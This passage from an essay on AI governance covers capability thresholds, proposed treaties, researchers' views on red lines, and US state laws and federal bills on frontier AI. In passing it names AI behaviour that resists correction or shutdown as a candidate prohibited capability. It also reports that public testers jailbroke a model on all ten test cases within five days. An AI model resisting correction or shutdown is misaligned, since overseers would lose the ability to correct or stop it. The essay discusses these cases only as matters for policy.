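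Another objection is that the tests are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the tasks AI was completing there. At METR's pace, a 33-fold gap would close in only about 18 months, or five doublings. But Naam's more important finding is that the horizon inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predict. Even if it doubled only once a year, it would grow 16-fold between reviews.

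The Protocol's members can act sooner than every four years, but its two six-month notice periods mean a change normally takes at least a year. At METR's pace, a year brings about a tenfold increase.

Reviewers could use AI to speed up their own work, but it may not help much with the hardest part, which is designing new tests of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to do this and that its staff judged none of the resulting tests useful.

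### Proposals that answer old failures

Each company now chooses its own thresholds, so outsiders can't easily tell whether one company's limit is stricter than another's. Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor with a shared way of measuring it. Companies could set stricter limits, and auditors could check the floor. For cyber attacks, they would calculate the damage that a model adds in a year:

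added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

N is the number of attempted attacks, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage from a success. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 per cent of 1,000 attempts succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $20 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the total rises to $45 million, so the model has added $25 million.

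The real inputs are much less certain. One estimate puts the world's losses from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), while victims reported $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. Anterola and colleagues use the $500 billion estimate as a rough anchor and describe their other values as illustrations. They give no number for biological weapons because there have been practically no sophisticated attacks in modern times to compare an estimate with.

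One proposal for AI research is to measure the usual rate of progress and check whether a new model breaks the trend. This avoids guessing at harms, and it covers the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But somebody would have to fix the baseline in advance. Otherwise rapid progress would become the new trend, and equally rapid progress later would no longer break it.

Finke addresses a different gap in earlier treaties, which rarely say when their purpose has been met. The proposal assumes that China and the members of NATO cap the computing power used to train a model. During the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the cap. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A country could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because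 the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

In 1985 governments signed an ozone convention that committed them to research but not to cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and they agreed on the cuts two years later. Finke argues that AI develops too fast for this order, so restrictions should come first and research should then determine when to relax them.

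Writing a good relaxation condition would be difficult. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total. They often got harmful output, but no tester did so on all ten test cases. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the smaller trial could have loosened its limit too early. The five-year term also shares a weakness with New START, because a government that wants the cap to end may only need to withhold its agreement.

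The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. In August *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* still treated agreement on which capabilities to prohibit as something for the future. For examples such as help with weapons of mass destruction and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown, it cites the 2025 report of the Athens Roundtable, a regular meeting on AI and the rule of law. Only 22 per cent of the provisions the paper found in 20 jurisdictions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI in those jurisdictions had the power to act on their findings, and neither did the UN's investigators in Syria.

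### Researchers divided

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the group was split over red lines, and even supporters saw problems with them.

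One problem was that a threshold precise enough to test may no longer match the danger. Another was checking compliance. A scientist at a leading company thought getting people to verify that they were following the rules would be "a nightmare", and some interviewees expected enforcement to require authoritarian control or surveillance they couldn't justify. Timing was also a problem, because a line drawn too early blocks useful work and one drawn too late doesn't help when people need it.

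Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Others saw some value in crude rules. One former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is close to Schelling's case for "no gas".

This is a small, self-selected group, and only one author developed the categories for sorting the answers. The interviews took place more than a year before Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI research. The interviews are useful for the arguments they contain, but they can't show what most researchers think now.

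### What the new laws leave to companies

In September 2026, consumer groups, AI safety groups and others wrote to US Senate leaders, asking Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk but let developers decide which capabilities create it and which safeguards are enough. Under both laws, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest developer covered. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier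 AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits.

California's incident-reporting rules also leave room for salami tactics. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*, they don't count related incidents together when each is too small to report, and they don't cover near misses.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would take more of the judgement away from developers. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December.

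| Law or bill | Status | Main requirements | Who tests or checks | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days | The developer | Thresholds and safeguards |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | The developer | Thresholds and safeguards |
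| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | Published framework, annual audit | The developer, then an outside auditor | Thresholds and safeguards |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Most of its safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | Independent organisations | How to make a model safe enough for approval |
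| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government safety standards, liability for what models do to third parties | Government evaluators inside the company | How to meet the standards |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original bill as creating a uniform national system to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original, has not formally backed it.

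The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. A rule that applied only at release would miss models kept in-house, and 17 of Field's 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to keep the models best at coding and research increasingly to themselves. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, or about five doublings at METR's pace, though emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once.

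The White House's AI task force has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Moving the decision to the government doesn't guarantee an impartial judge, as the certificates for Pakistan showed. A commerce secretary who wants American companies to stay ahead of China could have a reason to find a model safe. Independent testers would make a biased decision harder if they could publish their results.

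### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept this account of uranium and ozone and still argue that it is a poor guide to AI. Engineers can list the ways a nuclear reactor might fail and estimate a probability for each, as an American study did in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that this doesn't work for AI systems, because people use them for almost anything and they can fail in ways nobody listed. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts don't agree on what that is. On this view, a numerical AI threshold lacks the physical basis that made uranium enrichment limits meaningful.

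They also worry about choosing too early. One of Field's interviewees, a scientist at a leading company, said that AI might pass a threshold set today and it would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". By then the rule might have blocked useful progress, and people might take the next one less seriously. Anthropic has already faced a similar problem. In April 2026 it acknowledged that, taken at face value, its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already". It called this a very literal reading that missed the risks it cared about, and rewrote the threshold the following month. The company may well have been right about the risks, but the original threshold did not limit the models that reached it.

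This is a good argument against writing today's tests into permanent law, but a weaker one against having limits. The 1987 agreement to halve CFCs was far too mild, but that did little lasting harm because governments had arranged to review it. Scheduled reviews aren't always enough, however. The ABM Treaty required one every five years, yet 13 years after it was signed, American officials were arguing over whether its wording covered lasers. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could become outdated even faster. If training methods keep improving, a developer will eventually be able to build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations than that.
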